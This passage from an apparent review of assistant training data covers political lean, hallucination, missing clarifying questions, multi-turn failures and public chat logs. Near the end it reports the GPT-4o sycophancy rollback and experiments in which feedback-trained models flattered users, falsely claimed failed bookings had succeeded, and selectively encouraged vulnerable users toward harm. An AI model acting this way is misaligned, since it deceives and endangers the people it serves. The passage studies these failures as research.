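The lean may also come from documents that no annotator worked on. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found between 1.66 and 6.29 times as many left-leaning as right-leaning documents in the training sets of open models. Across eight policy issues, the positions in the data correlated strongly with those of the models (r = 0.88). But eight issues is a small sample, and *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025), which used questions from US Supreme Court cases, found no significant correlation between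 models' leanings and their post-training data. Pretraining text also can't fully explain the lean of OpenAI's early models, because the opinions of their base versions were closest to those of moderates and people on low incomes.

*PoliticsBench* (2026) used role-played political scenarios to score eight models from different developers on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39, while Grok was slightly right of centre on average, though not significantly so. Because the other seven lean the same way, the quirks of any one workforce are an unlikely cause. Something the companies share would better explain the lean, such as web text, similar instructions to annotators, or training on one another's output.

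### Confidence

In a 2023 talk, John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, discussed trainers who know facts that the model doesn't. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports his example of a training question that asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo. If the model never learned the title, training on the correct answer teaches it to give a title even when it doesn't know one. When the writer knows less than the model, the model learns to hold back things it does know.

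Suppose a trainer writes replies to questions about 100 minor films. The trainer knows 80 of the answers and writes "I don't know" for the rest. The model learned 50 of the 100 answers in pretraining, and which ones it learned is unrelated to which ones the trainer knows.

| Trainer's reply | Model knows the answer | Model doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| gives the answer | 40 | 40 |
| "I don't know" | 10 | 10 |

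The model can't see what the trainer knew. To minimise its loss on new questions of this kind, it should give an answer with probability

$$P(\text{trainer answers} \mid \text{what the model knows})$$

which is 80% in both columns. On another 100 such questions, it would therefore make up 40 answers and decline to give 10 that it knew. None of the trainer's replies was false.

In practice, trainers and models can both usually answer questions about famous films correctly, so whether a model can answer a question correctly helps it predict whether the trainer will answer. If the trainer had answered 95% of the questions the model could answer correctly and 65% of the others, the model would invent about 33 answers instead of 40.

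A trainer could avoid the problem by putting every necessary fact into the conversation. As *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated* points out, this is impractical because so much information is implicit, and a trainer who leaves something out gets no warning, since the model just guesses.

Gekhman and colleagues tested part of the argument in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They fine-tuned a model to answer factual questions from memory, and varied the proportion of training examples whose answers it didn't already know. The model learned these examples significantly more slowly than those that agreed with what it knew, and its tendency to give false answers rose linearly as it learned them. The linear rise suggests that even a few unfamiliar facts do some harm. But since the model learns these facts late, stopping training early should avoid much of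 the damage.

This is the clearest evidence in this area that demonstrations alone can cause a trait, because the experiment involved no ratings. The reason false answers increase is less clear. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews later work that suggests two mechanisms. Katie Kang and colleagues (2024) found that a fine-tuned model answers unfamiliar questions the way its training examples answered other unfamiliar questions. This is Schulman's mechanism, and it implies that examples of "I don't know" would help if they matched the gaps in the model's knowledge. Sun and colleagues (2025) found instead that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts. A model that has just learned a film title might give it when asked about other films, without having learned a general habit of bluffing.

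Schulman thought reinforcement learning could reduce the problem, since it trains the model on its own attempts. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs 3. A model that is right with probability $p$ gains on average by answering only if

$$p - 3(1-p) > 0$$

or when $p$ is above 75%. To earn the most points, it has to use its own uncertainty, which the trainer's replies told it nothing about.

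This works only if the rater can recognise a wrong answer. A rater who has never heard of the film may reward a confident invention or mark down a true answer that sounds unlikely. If the same person also wrote the demonstrations, their gap in knowledge affects both stages, and we can't tell from a false answer at which stage the assistant learned to guess.

Gekhman and colleagues also used sets of factual questions rather than contractors' dialogues, so their result doesn't show how often early trainers wrote down facts that the model lacked. They didn't test the other half of Schulman's argument, about writers who know less than the model. That half may matter more now than in 2022, because models have since come to know more than most of the people who could be hired to write for them.

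## What the model learns about users from scripted users

Loss masking keeps a model from learning to write like the users in its training data, but the model still learns which reply follows which message. In a scripted dialogue, the trainer who chose the reply also wrote the user's message, and so already knew what it meant.

### Answering when the meaning is already known

Let $u$ be the user's message, $m$ what the user meant by it, and $r$ the reply. The model never sees $m$, so the best it can do is learn the average of the trainers' replies over everything users meant by that message:

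$$p(r \mid u) = \sum_m p(m \mid u)\; p(r \mid u, m)$$

If trainers who know the user's intended meaning $m$ never write a reply that asks about it, the probability of asking is zero for every $m$, so the sum is also zero, however ambiguous the message $u$ is. Replies by a second person who sees only $u$ could teach the model which wordings call for a question.

Suppose 70% of the users who ask for a shorter cover letter, as in the earlier example, want a light trim and 30% want a single page. A model that copied the trainers perfectly would trim lightly 70% of the time and cut to a page 30%. It would do what the user wanted in 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, of cases and would never ask which they meant. Real models are also pretrained on many conversations in which people do ask, so SFT may not remove the habit completely.

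Scripted users also tend to be clear, complete and easily satisfied, as in OpenAssistant's guidelines and Google's failed cinema booking. Many never react to the assistant's answer, because the example ends after one reply. A model trained on such data may learn to treat the first message as containing everything it needs.

Real requests are less tidy than scripted ones. Naous and colleagues describe users who put partial effort into each message and refine the request as they go. GPT-4o scored 57.4% in coding and maths conversations with a simulator trained on real users' messages, compared with 74.6% in a more conventional simulation. This is indirect evidence about scripted prompts, because the conventional simulated user was a model rather than a labeller.

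### Training on the user's words as well

One way to get more out of the user's half is to stop masking it. In *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on seven datasets with and without the mask. Without it, the loss covered everything except the template's markers. The benefit depended on the data. On a set of 13,533 examples with long prompts and short answers, removing the mask raised the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model from 4.4% to 9.8%. On LIMA, a set of about 1,000 carefully chosen examples, the win rate hardly changed (33.1% and 32.9%).

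Shi and colleagues attribute the gains to less overfitting. The models trained without a mask had higher loss on the training examples but lower loss on new ones, and their outputs copied less wording from the training replies. If they are right, predicting the prompt helps mainly because it stops the model from memorising a small number of short answers.

A developer can also give the user's words partial weight. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, used the loss

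$$L = -\,\frac{\lambda_p \sum_{\text{user}} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}) \;+\; \lambda_r \sum_{\text{assistant}} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{N}$$

where $N$ counts the tokens with non-zero weight. Ordinary masking sets $\lambda_p = 0$ and $\lambda_r = 1$. In the exchange about the capital of Peru, the user's four tokens had a total loss of 10.13 and the assistant's three had 2.30. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the question would still supply 52% of the loss, because people's questions are so much harder to predict than the answers.

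The experiments covered 35 combinations of prompt and reply weights on five base models and three datasets, for a total of 525 training runs. Ordinary masking never gave the best average score over five benchmarks, and full weight on both prompts and replies did so in only one of the 15 pairings of model and dataset. The best weights beat ordinary masking by 6.55% on average. This somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because it compares one fixed setting with the best of 35. The gain for Llama 3.2 3B was under 2% on every dataset. More surprisingly, training with weight only on the prompts often made a base model better at following instructions.

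Most of these benchmarks test knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following, and none tests whether the model has become better at inferring what its users want. Training on scripted user messages might even make it worse at this, by skewing its predictions toward users like the scripted ones. Some developers of recent models still leave user messages out of the training loss. *Motif 3* computes the loss only on tokens in assistant replies, including for an extra objective that predicts several tokens ahead.

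### What the model expects the user to do next

A model trained only on replies can still write a user's message if the software starts a user turn and lets the model continue. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle, 2026) used this to test eleven open-weight models, which answered benchmark questions and then wrote the user's next message. A judging model decided whether that message reacted to the answer, for example by correcting it or asking for more detail.

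The models rarely reacted to an answer when they chose the most probable token at every step. The Qwen3.5 models ranged from 0.8 to 397 billion parameters. Their accuracy on school maths problems rose with size from about 42% to 97%, but none of them reacted to its maths answers more than 1% of the time. The Qwen models that were tested repeated the original question in 78.5% of cases across all the benchmarks. The gpt-oss models mostly repeated the assistant's answer, and GLM-4.7 often went on planning as if it were still the assistant.

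Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that single-turn training data or the conventions of the chat template may be responsible. The benchmarks probably contribute too, since someone who has just received the right answer to a maths problem may have nothing more to say. On real health conversations, a two-billion-parameter Qwen model reacted 36.7% of the time without any special training. The ability also seems to be partly present but suppressed, since the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model's rate on maths problems rose from zero to 22% with more random sampling.

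Their training experiment bears most directly on masking. They expanded 200 maths problems into about 5,000 examples of collaborative conversation, averaging five turns, and fine-tuned the two-billion-parameter model with the loss on the assistant's turns only. The fine-tuned model reacted as a user 48% of the time on an instruction-following benchmark, up from 1%, and 54.4% of the time on the health conversations. Training on replies to a different kind of user had changed what the model wrote as the user, even though no user token counted towards the loss. Maths accuracy fell from 62.9% to 40.3%. A reinforcement learning version kept the accuracy but raised the rate on the instruction-following benchmark to only 10%.

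### Checking what the other person means

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, compared models with people at establishing common ground, the shared understanding that a conversation relies on. They counted three ways of doing it:

- A clarification asks what the other person meant, as in "Oh, like a head girl?"
- A follow-up question asks for more about something already understood.
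- An acknowledgement only signals understanding, as in "I see."

The researchers took 100 conversations each from collections of emotional support, language teaching and charity fundraising. For each message by the supporter, teacher or fundraiser, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation up to that point and had it write the next message in the same role. GPT-4 then classified the human and GPT-3.5 messages. The table gives the percentage of messages of each kind, first for people and then for GPT-3.5.

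| Setting | Follow-up | Acknowledgement | Clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 27.9 / 10.8 | 12.9 / 1.1 | 3.1 / 0.0 |
| Teaching | 12.0 / 11.6 | 16.6 / 5.7 | 3.8 / 0.6 |
| Fundraising | 8.2 / 1.7 | 6.1 / 1.8 | 0.3 / 0.0 |

On average, the model was 77.5% less likely to use one of these acts. It almost never asked for clarification, although in the teaching conversations it asked follow-up questions about as often as the teachers did.

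A model could also ask often but at the wrong moments. To catch this, Shaikh and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement about where an act belongs, and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, GPT-3.5 and the original speakers averaged 11 for follow-ups and 0.2 for clarifications. Two people doing the emotional-support task averaged about 37.5 across the three acts, so even people often disagree about when to ask.

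Telling the model to ask more questions didn't fix their timing. When instructed to clarify when necessary and to use follow-up questions, GPT-3.5 asked follow-ups in 42% of its emotional-support messages, 1.5 times the rate of the human supporters. Its agreement with them on when to clarify fell slightly below chance.

To find which training stage was responsible, the researchers trained Mistral 7B on synthetic dialogues with SFT and then with DPO, saving ten checkpoints in each stage. Agreement with people didn't change during SFT. It fell during DPO for all three acts, and the correlations between training steps and agreement ranged from −0.70 to −0.89. A plausible reason is that 18.4% of the rejected replies in the preference data contained a question, compared with 13.8% of the preferred ones.

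This is fairly good evidence that preference training of that kind reduces agreement, but SFT may also contribute. The first of ten evenly spaced checkpoints comes about a tenth of the way through training, and SFT could have much of its effect before then, as in experiments by Bhatia and colleagues where nearly all of one model's shift towards neutral answers on immigration had happened by that point. Less frequent clarification doesn't fully explain the drop in agreement, since the final DPO model asked for clarification in 0.9% of messages and the SFT model in only 0.5%. People did so in 3.1%, so the model's rate was already well below theirs before preference training began.

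An OpenAI model trained much like the older InstructGPT series asked follow-up questions in 29% of its emotional-support messages, about as often as people, which counts against blaming early demonstrations. But it asked for clarification in only 0.1% of them.

### Requests that arrive in pieces

If a model treats the first message as complete, it should do badly when important details come later. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested this by splitting complete requests from existing benchmarks into pieces. In one complete request, the user asks how long Jay will need to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the other facts one message at a time.

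A model that responds as soon as it has the rate and the target will give an answer of three hours. When it learns that Jay loses eight snowballs an hour to melting, it has to change the answer to five. It could avoid the mistake by asking whether anything else affects the count, or by waiting.

The researchers split 600 requests into pieces, covering code, database queries, software commands, maths, table captions and summaries. GPT-4o-mini played the user, revealing at most one piece per message and choosing whichever fitted the conversation. They ran every request ten times on each of 15 models, for more than 200,000 conversations in total. The average score was 39% lower than when the models received the whole request at once. Every model lost between a third and a half of its score, and the strongest lost about as much as the weakest. The two reasoning models did no better, possibly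 because their replies were a third longer and longer replies tend to contain more assumptions.

For each request, Laban and colleagues defined a model's aptitude as its 90th-percentile score over the ten runs, and its unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. A model that solves a maths problem in six runs out of ten has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. One that solves it every time has the same aptitude and an unreliability of zero. Splitting the requests lowered aptitude by 16% but more than doubled unreliability. The models could often still do the tasks, but a bad guess early in a conversation could make them fail.

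Further tests on four of the six tasks help to locate the problem. The figures are average scores out of 100.

| How the request arrives | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, all at once | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| The pieces as a list, all at once | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, repeating earlier pieces | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per message, then all of them restated | 66.5 | 76.6 |

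Scores fell only slightly when the pieces came as a list, so the rewording can't be the main cause. In the last row, the final message holds the same information as the list, but GPT-4o scored 14 points lower. The difference must come from the earlier conversation, which includes the model's own premature answers. Laban and colleagues found that models relied too heavily on those answers and gave too little weight to messages in the middle of the conversation.

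The simulated user is unusual in never volunteering two details at once. But in a smaller experiment, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable even when the researchers split a request into only two pieces.

Results from 2026 show that the problem persists but is not inevitable. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that look up documents before answering, with each question spread over several messages. Most systems became less accurate and less reliable, but at least one model kept nearly all of its single-message performance. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used real patients' questions and follow-ups, and GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next. The follow-ups are new questions rather than missing parts of the first, so the score may have fallen because they are harder. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and its successors may do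 better.

*Found in Conversation* (2026) reports the most encouraging result. It used SFT to teach Llama 3.1 8B to hold off answering while a request was still incomplete, then trained its final answer to match what the same model would have said if given the whole request. The model's score on requests split across turns rose from 44.7% to 71.7%. Replacing GPT-4o-mini's examples of holding off with the model's own gave 70.1%, so the improvement didn't depend on a stronger teacher. The model could already solve many more of these tasks, and had failed them largely because it answered too early.

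### Other explanations for the missing questions

We would expect all of this from a model trained on users who write clear, complete requests, but no study found so far isolates single authorship as the cause. Single-turn data would have much the same effect. If a training example ends after the first reply, a clarifying question is a poor reply because the user never gets to answer it. This would be true even if different people wrote the request and the reply.

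Raters may matter more than either. When they compare two replies in isolation, one that answers usually looks more helpful than one that asks for more information. Reinforcement learning on complete problems also rewards answering at once. Laban and colleagues tested 15 models from eight families, with widely varying proportions of human-written data, and all had the same weakness. A shared reliance on single-turn training and evaluation explains that better than the working habits of particular contractors, although models trained on other models' replies could have acquired those habits too.

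To test this directly, researchers could collect a set of ambiguous requests, have their authors continue half the conversations alone, and give the other half to strangers who could ask the authors what they meant. They would keep the number of turns equal, train one copy of a base model on each half without preference training, and compare how the two copies handled new ambiguous requests.

### Inferring who the user is

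Assistants infer things about the user as well as the request. In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of a Llama 2 chat model. Such a probe can be as simple as a weighted sum of the activations, so its success shows that the information is there in an accessible form, but not that the model uses it. The experiment by Holmov and colleagues, in which changing the inferred income changed the travel recommendations, is better evidence of use.

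The model probably first learned to guess a writer's age and schooling in pretraining, where such guesses help it predict what comes next. Assistant training could still change how much each detail about a person affects the answer.

In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this in OLMo 3 and six other pairs of base and trained models. They described a person to the model in a sentence, such as "You accept moderate risk", and asked which of two options it would choose. They changed one attribute at a time and recorded the change in the log odds of the answer, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. If stating a higher tolerance for risk raises the base model's probability of choosing an option from 50% to 60%, the effect is 0.41. If training doubles the effect, the same change in the description raises the trained model's probability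 from 50% to 69%.

In OLMo 3, SFT strengthened the attribute's effect in 157 of the 171 combinations of attribute and question type. The effect of gender shrank for all three question types, so SFT did not simply make the model respond more strongly to every description. DPO was much closer to uniform scaling. Compared with predicting no change, multiplying every effect by the same number reduced the squared error by only 3% for SFT, but by 73% for DPO.

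But the personas in this study are roles for the model to play, not descriptions of the user. A model that answers differently when playing a 70-year-old may not do so when the user is 70. To find out, Zhou and colleagues would have to move the same sentences into the user's own message. OLMo 3's SFT data also included millions of model-written replies, so the result provides little evidence about paid writers.

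### Users who don't yet know what they want

Unlike age and education, a user's wishes may not exist before the conversation starts. *DISCOVERLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson, dislikes the formal draft, and can only suggest "maybe a unique tone?" Asking what kind of tone doesn't help, because the user doesn't know. After seeing a draft that is too emotional and one that is too distant, the user realises that the essay should be revealing but restrained.

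A trainer writing both sides would find it hard to script a user who gradually works out what they want during the conversation, because the trainer already knows the ending. Kim and colleagues instead built a simulated user that does this. They started with finished stories, articles and drawings. A model listed everything specific about each one, made the list vaguer in several steps, and arranged the results in a tree. For example, "includes an animal" leads to "includes a pet", which leads to "includes a cat".

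The simulated user starts with only the vaguest wishes and can't ask for anything it hasn't discovered. At each turn, it can discover only the children of wishes it has already discovered. It discovers one when the assistant asks about it directly or produces something that satisfies it. Enough near misses will also reveal a wish. For example, a story about a dog might make the user vaguely aware of wanting a smaller animal.

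Each reply $r_t$ earns the reward

$$R(r_t) = |I_{t+1}| - |I_t| - \min\big(\lambda \max(0,\, n_t - \tau),\, 1\big)$$

where $n_t$ is the reply's length in tokens, $\tau$ is the length allowed without penalty, and $\lambda$ sets how quickly the penalty grows. With $\lambda = 0.002$, a reply that reveals two wishes but runs 300 tokens over the limit earns 2 − 0.6, or 1.4. A short reply that reveals nothing earns zero. The penalty never exceeds 1, so revealing a wish always pays for the extra words.

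The team used 500 works in each of three areas (creative writing, technical writing and drawing) to generate five-turn training conversations. They sampled several replies at each turn and kept the best for SFT, or paired better and worse ones for DPO. For one model, they added reinforcement learning on the reward itself. Compared with the best alternative in each case, the trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B uncovered around 10% more of the hidden wishes in conversations that were 32% shorter.

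Instructing models to help users work out what they wanted gave mixed results. The instruction led Qwen to offer concrete options, and its discovery score in creative writing rose from 35.2% to 39.0%. It led Llama to ask questions that the simulated user couldn't answer, and its score in drawing fell from 45.6% to 40.0%. An earlier model trained to ask for clarification had the same problem. Asking more questions therefore doesn't always help when a model has learned to expect complete requests, and sometimes a rough draft works better.

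The simulated user is artificially simple. Its wishes come from a finished work, it never changes its mind, and the researchers used the same kind of user for training and most of the testing. A study with 75 crowdworkers is therefore more persuasive. They did writing tasks without knowing which model they were using, and they were more satisfied and finished sooner with the DiscoverLLM model. Some said it seemed to "anticipate" what they wanted. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that people who start with no direction may form their wishes from whatever the assistant shows them, which would give the assistant more influence over the result than the word "discover" implies.

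## Conversations logged from real users

Kim and colleagues had to build a simulated user who works out what they want as the conversation goes on. Companies that run assistants have real users who do this, and can record what they type. These logs solve much of the problem with invented users, since real users have their own purposes and can't know what the assistant will say. But the assistant's replies in the logs usually come from a model, and a new assistant trained on them learns to imitate that model.

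### Three public collections

Researchers outside the large companies have worked mainly with ShareGPT, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. ShareGPT was a website where people posted ChatGPT conversations. LMSYS's *Vicuna* describes how the research group fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA model on about 70,000 of these conversations to make a chatbot called Vicuna, released in March 2023. People chose what to post, so the collection probably favours conversations that went well or amused someone.

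LMSYS then put Vicuna and other models online for free and let visitors chat with one model or compare two. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) released a million of these conversations as *LMSYS-Chat-1M*. They think most of the users were hobbyists and researchers trying out new models.

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected WildChat by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for permission to publish the chats. They hosted the service on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, so they expect that many users worked in computing. About 16% of the users had Russian internet addresses and 10% had Chinese ones, probably because OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT in either country.

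| | ShareGPT | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | about 94,000 in one version | 1,000,000 | 1,039,785 |
| Period | online by March 2023 | April to August 2023 | April 2023 to May 2024 |
| Internet addresses | unknown | 210,479 | 204,736 |
| Assistant | ChatGPT | 25 models, about half the chats with Vicuna | GPT-3.5 (76%) and GPT-4 (24%) |

A larger release of WildChat runs to July 2025, but its later months are less reliable. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in daily traffic and excluded data from September 2024 onwards to avoid most of the activity that wasn't conversation.

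### Preparing a log for training

WildChat required users to accept a data agreement and then confirm, in a second window, that the researchers could publish their chats. LMSYS relied on its website's terms of use for consent. ShareGPT's users published their conversations themselves, but publishing a chat doesn't necessarily mean agreeing to let a company train on it.

The next step is to remove personal details. LMSYS tried to delete every conversation that contained any. Zhao and colleagues kept the conversations but used software to find and remove names, phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers in ten languages. They also replaced each internet address with a hash, a scrambled code that is always the same for a given address. Researchers can therefore link one person's chats and study their habits over time. Linking chats also increases the privacy risk, because details that identify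 nobody in one chat may identify someone when combined with details from others.

Developers then usually filter the conversations. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), a study of how assistants fail, started with WildChat's 478,498 English conversations and excluded immediate refusals and any conversations that WildChat's labels marked as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable. The unclassifiable conversations included messages too ambiguous to categorise. These exclusions are reasonable for the study's purpose, but a developer who filtered training data this way would lose some of the confused users that scripted dialogues lack.

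### What real users type

Zhao and colleagues measured message length in several datasets and ran OpenAI's moderation filter over them. The table gives the average length of a user's message and the share of user messages that the filter flagged.

| Dataset | Who wrote the user's half | Tokens per message | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | employees | 110 | 0.00% |
| OpenAssistant | volunteers | 33 | 0.53% |
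| ShareGPT | ChatGPT users | 94 | 0.16% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | visitors comparing models | 70 | 3.08% |
| WildChat | users of a free chatbot | 296 | 6.05% |

Dolly's scripted messages are longer than LMSYS's real ones, probably because some of them include a passage for the assistant to work from. The standard deviation of message length in WildChat is more than five times the mean, so a minority of very long messages raises its average.

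The flagged messages are mostly sexual rather than hostile. In WildChat, 88.5% of them contain sexual content, while the filter found harassment in only 0.70% of all turns, not far above OpenAssistant's 0.46%. A few people can also contribute a lot of this material. For example, one prompt for getting around ChatGPT's restrictions appears 3,903 times in WildChat but came from only 211 users. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) found that adversarial and explicit prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M tend to come early in a conversation, as one might expect if users are testing the model's limits.

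Real users' messages are more ambiguous than scripted ones. One WildChat message reads, in full, "buying a car from a junkyard that hasnt ran since 1975". The person might want a checklist, a price or a warning. OpenAssistant's guidelines would have ruled out this message both for its spelling and for its lack of a clear request. Another user asks whether it is wrong to feel depressed, and in the next message asks for a web page for splitting a bill. A trainer who invented the first question would probably have stayed on the subject.

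Topics also vary between the logs, so a developer who wants conversations from real users has to choose which users. In a sample of English conversations from WildChat, 62% of opening messages asked for help with writing and 7% were about code, whereas most topics in LMSYS-Chat-1M involved software. *WildVis* (2024), which describes a tool for exploring both collections, found a cluster of WildChat requests for Midjourney prompts (instructions for an image generator) and a cluster about chemistry in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Zheng and colleagues suspect that scripts submitted some of the repetitive clusters in LMSYS-Chat-1M in batches.

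About 59% of WildChat conversations end after one exchange, and the log doesn't show whether the user was satisfied or gave up. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had GPT-4o classify the user messages in longer conversations:

| Kind of message | Share |
|---|---|
| Opening request | 27.1% |
| New request | 40.4% |
| Another attempt, with feedback or clarification | 26.5% |
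| The same request repeated | 4.8% |
| Praise | 1.3% |

After the fifth turn, 83% of messages were further attempts with feedback. These are the turns that a single author has most trouble inventing.

Estimates of how common feedback is depend on what counts as feedback. Jin and colleagues' figures imply that about 36% of follow-up messages contain it. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled a small sample by hand and found feedback in 30 of 34 second messages from WildChat. Their categories include asking the assistant for missing information, which another classifier might label as a new request.

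### Whose assistant the model copies

A model trained on WildChat's replies learns to imitate ChatGPT directly. Training on LMSYS-Chat-1M often has the same effect indirectly, because about half of its conversations are with Vicuna, which was itself trained on ChatGPT's replies from ShareGPT. A new model trained on that half would get user messages from a great variety of real people, but the replies it learned to give would come from an imitation of ChatGPT.

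Logged replies also depend on which version of the assistant was in use at the time. In April and May 2023, ChatGPT's replies in WildChat were toxic more often than its users' messages. The rate of toxic replies fell sharply after OpenAI updated the model on 27 June. A model trained on the spring replies would therefore learn to be less careful than one trained on the autumn replies, even if the users' messages were the same.

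Copying a logged model's replies can still produce a capable assistant when that model is better than the one being trained. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on WildChat's replies, and it scored 6.35 out of 10 on MT-bench, a test graded by GPT-4. Meta's chat version of Llama 2 7B, which had also had preference training, scored 6.26, and GPT-3.5 scored 7.94.

Zheng and colleagues compared two sources of replies. They trained one copy of a Llama model on 45,000 conversations with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and another copy on 39,000 conversations in which users had voted for an open model's answer. The first scored 6.03 and the second 5.86. Zheng and colleagues attribute the gap to the quality of the open models' answers, but the second copy was also trained on little more than half as many tokens, which may have contributed.

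The advantage disappears once the model being trained is better than the one that wrote the replies. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a more recent model, on replies from a subset of WildChat with a lot of user feedback. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 37.9% to 18.9%, and its accuracy at following precise instructions fell from 81.9% to 73.2%. Some of the replies came from GPT-3.5, and users expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. SFT makes a reply more probable even if the user then complained about it.

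These tests measure ability rather than character. Bhatia and colleagues provide better evidence about character in an experiment where a base model trained on WildChat took on ChatGPT's neutral position on immigration.

The alternative is to keep the user's messages and write new replies. Zheng and colleagues recommend this for LMSYS-Chat-1M because they consider the prompts valuable on their own. Jin and colleagues did it with WildChat, using Llama 3.1 8B to replace every ChatGPT reply. The new replies have Llama's character instead of ChatGPT's, and they may not fit the user's later messages. If a user complained that ChatGPT's answer had no figures, and Llama's replacement is full of them, the training data now contains a user who objects for no reason. Paying people to write the replies would avoid copying a model, but the same mismatch could arise in any conversation with a second turn.

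### Training for users' approval

Developers can use users' reactions to improve on the logged replies. The simplest method is to reward whatever users like, which OpenAI tried in an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. In response, OpenAI changed the model's system message on Sunday night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

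The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a further reward in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

A simple weighted average shows how this can happen. Let the total reward be

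$$R = (1-w)\,r_{\text{main}} + w\,r_{\text{thumbs}}$$

where $w$ is the weight on users' ratings. Suppose a frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 with users, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. With $w = 0.2$, the frank reply wins by 0.72 to 0.66. With $w = 0.4$, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.64. Nobody has decided to reward flattery, and each signal may be sensible by itself. OpenAI hasn't published its weights.

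OpenAI said it released the update because its automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the model in advance liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and sided with the users. The user trial was poorly suited to catching sycophancy because its measures included the same thumbs ratings that the model had just been trained to improve.

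OpenAI has the best access to the facts, but its account isn't an experiment. It describes the ratings as "likely amplifying" the shift, and it hasn't reported results from removing only the ratings.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had tested the mechanism several months earlier with simulated users. They started from Llama 3 8B, already trained to be safe, and repeatedly collected conversations, labelled the replies that the simulated user rated especially high or low, and trained on those labels. The conversations covered four situations:

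- Users who wanted to do something harmful, such as return to a drug, liked replies that supported them. The model learned to encourage them.
- Users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed. They disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see it themselves, so the model learned to say that the booking had gone through.
- Users were unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
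- Users asked political questions that revealed their opinions. The model learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion.

In the first situation, the researchers then made only 2% of the users susceptible, describing them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage those users and gave sound advice to nearly everyone else. Encouraging everyone would have lost approval from the other 98%, so a model earned the most reward by telling the two groups apart. The model behaved the same way when the descriptions didn't call anyone gullible.

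The safeguards helped only partly. Mixing in ordinary safety data, up to three quarters of the total, did little to stop the harmful advice, but it improved the model's scores on standard tests, which could mislead a developer. Using a second model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but the assistant then began to discourage people from booking at all, asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Existing sycophancy tests often showed little change, even in the most harmful models.

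No real person took part in these experiments, and the researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour. The results show what a model can learn from such users, but not how common they are. But real logs give some reason for concern. Liu and colleagues found that messages leading to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and that people often praised a model for going along with an improper request.

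### Learning from users' corrections

A correction contains more information than a thumbs-down, because it often explains what went wrong. Kleine Buening and colleagues use it without copying the logged reply. Their method has the model read the same reply twice, once with only the conversation before it and once with the user's next message added as a hint. For each token $y_i$ of the reply, they calculate

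$$A_i = \log \frac{p(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

where $x$ is the conversation up to the reply and $o$ is the user's next message. Training makes tokens with a positive score more probable and those with a negative score less probable.

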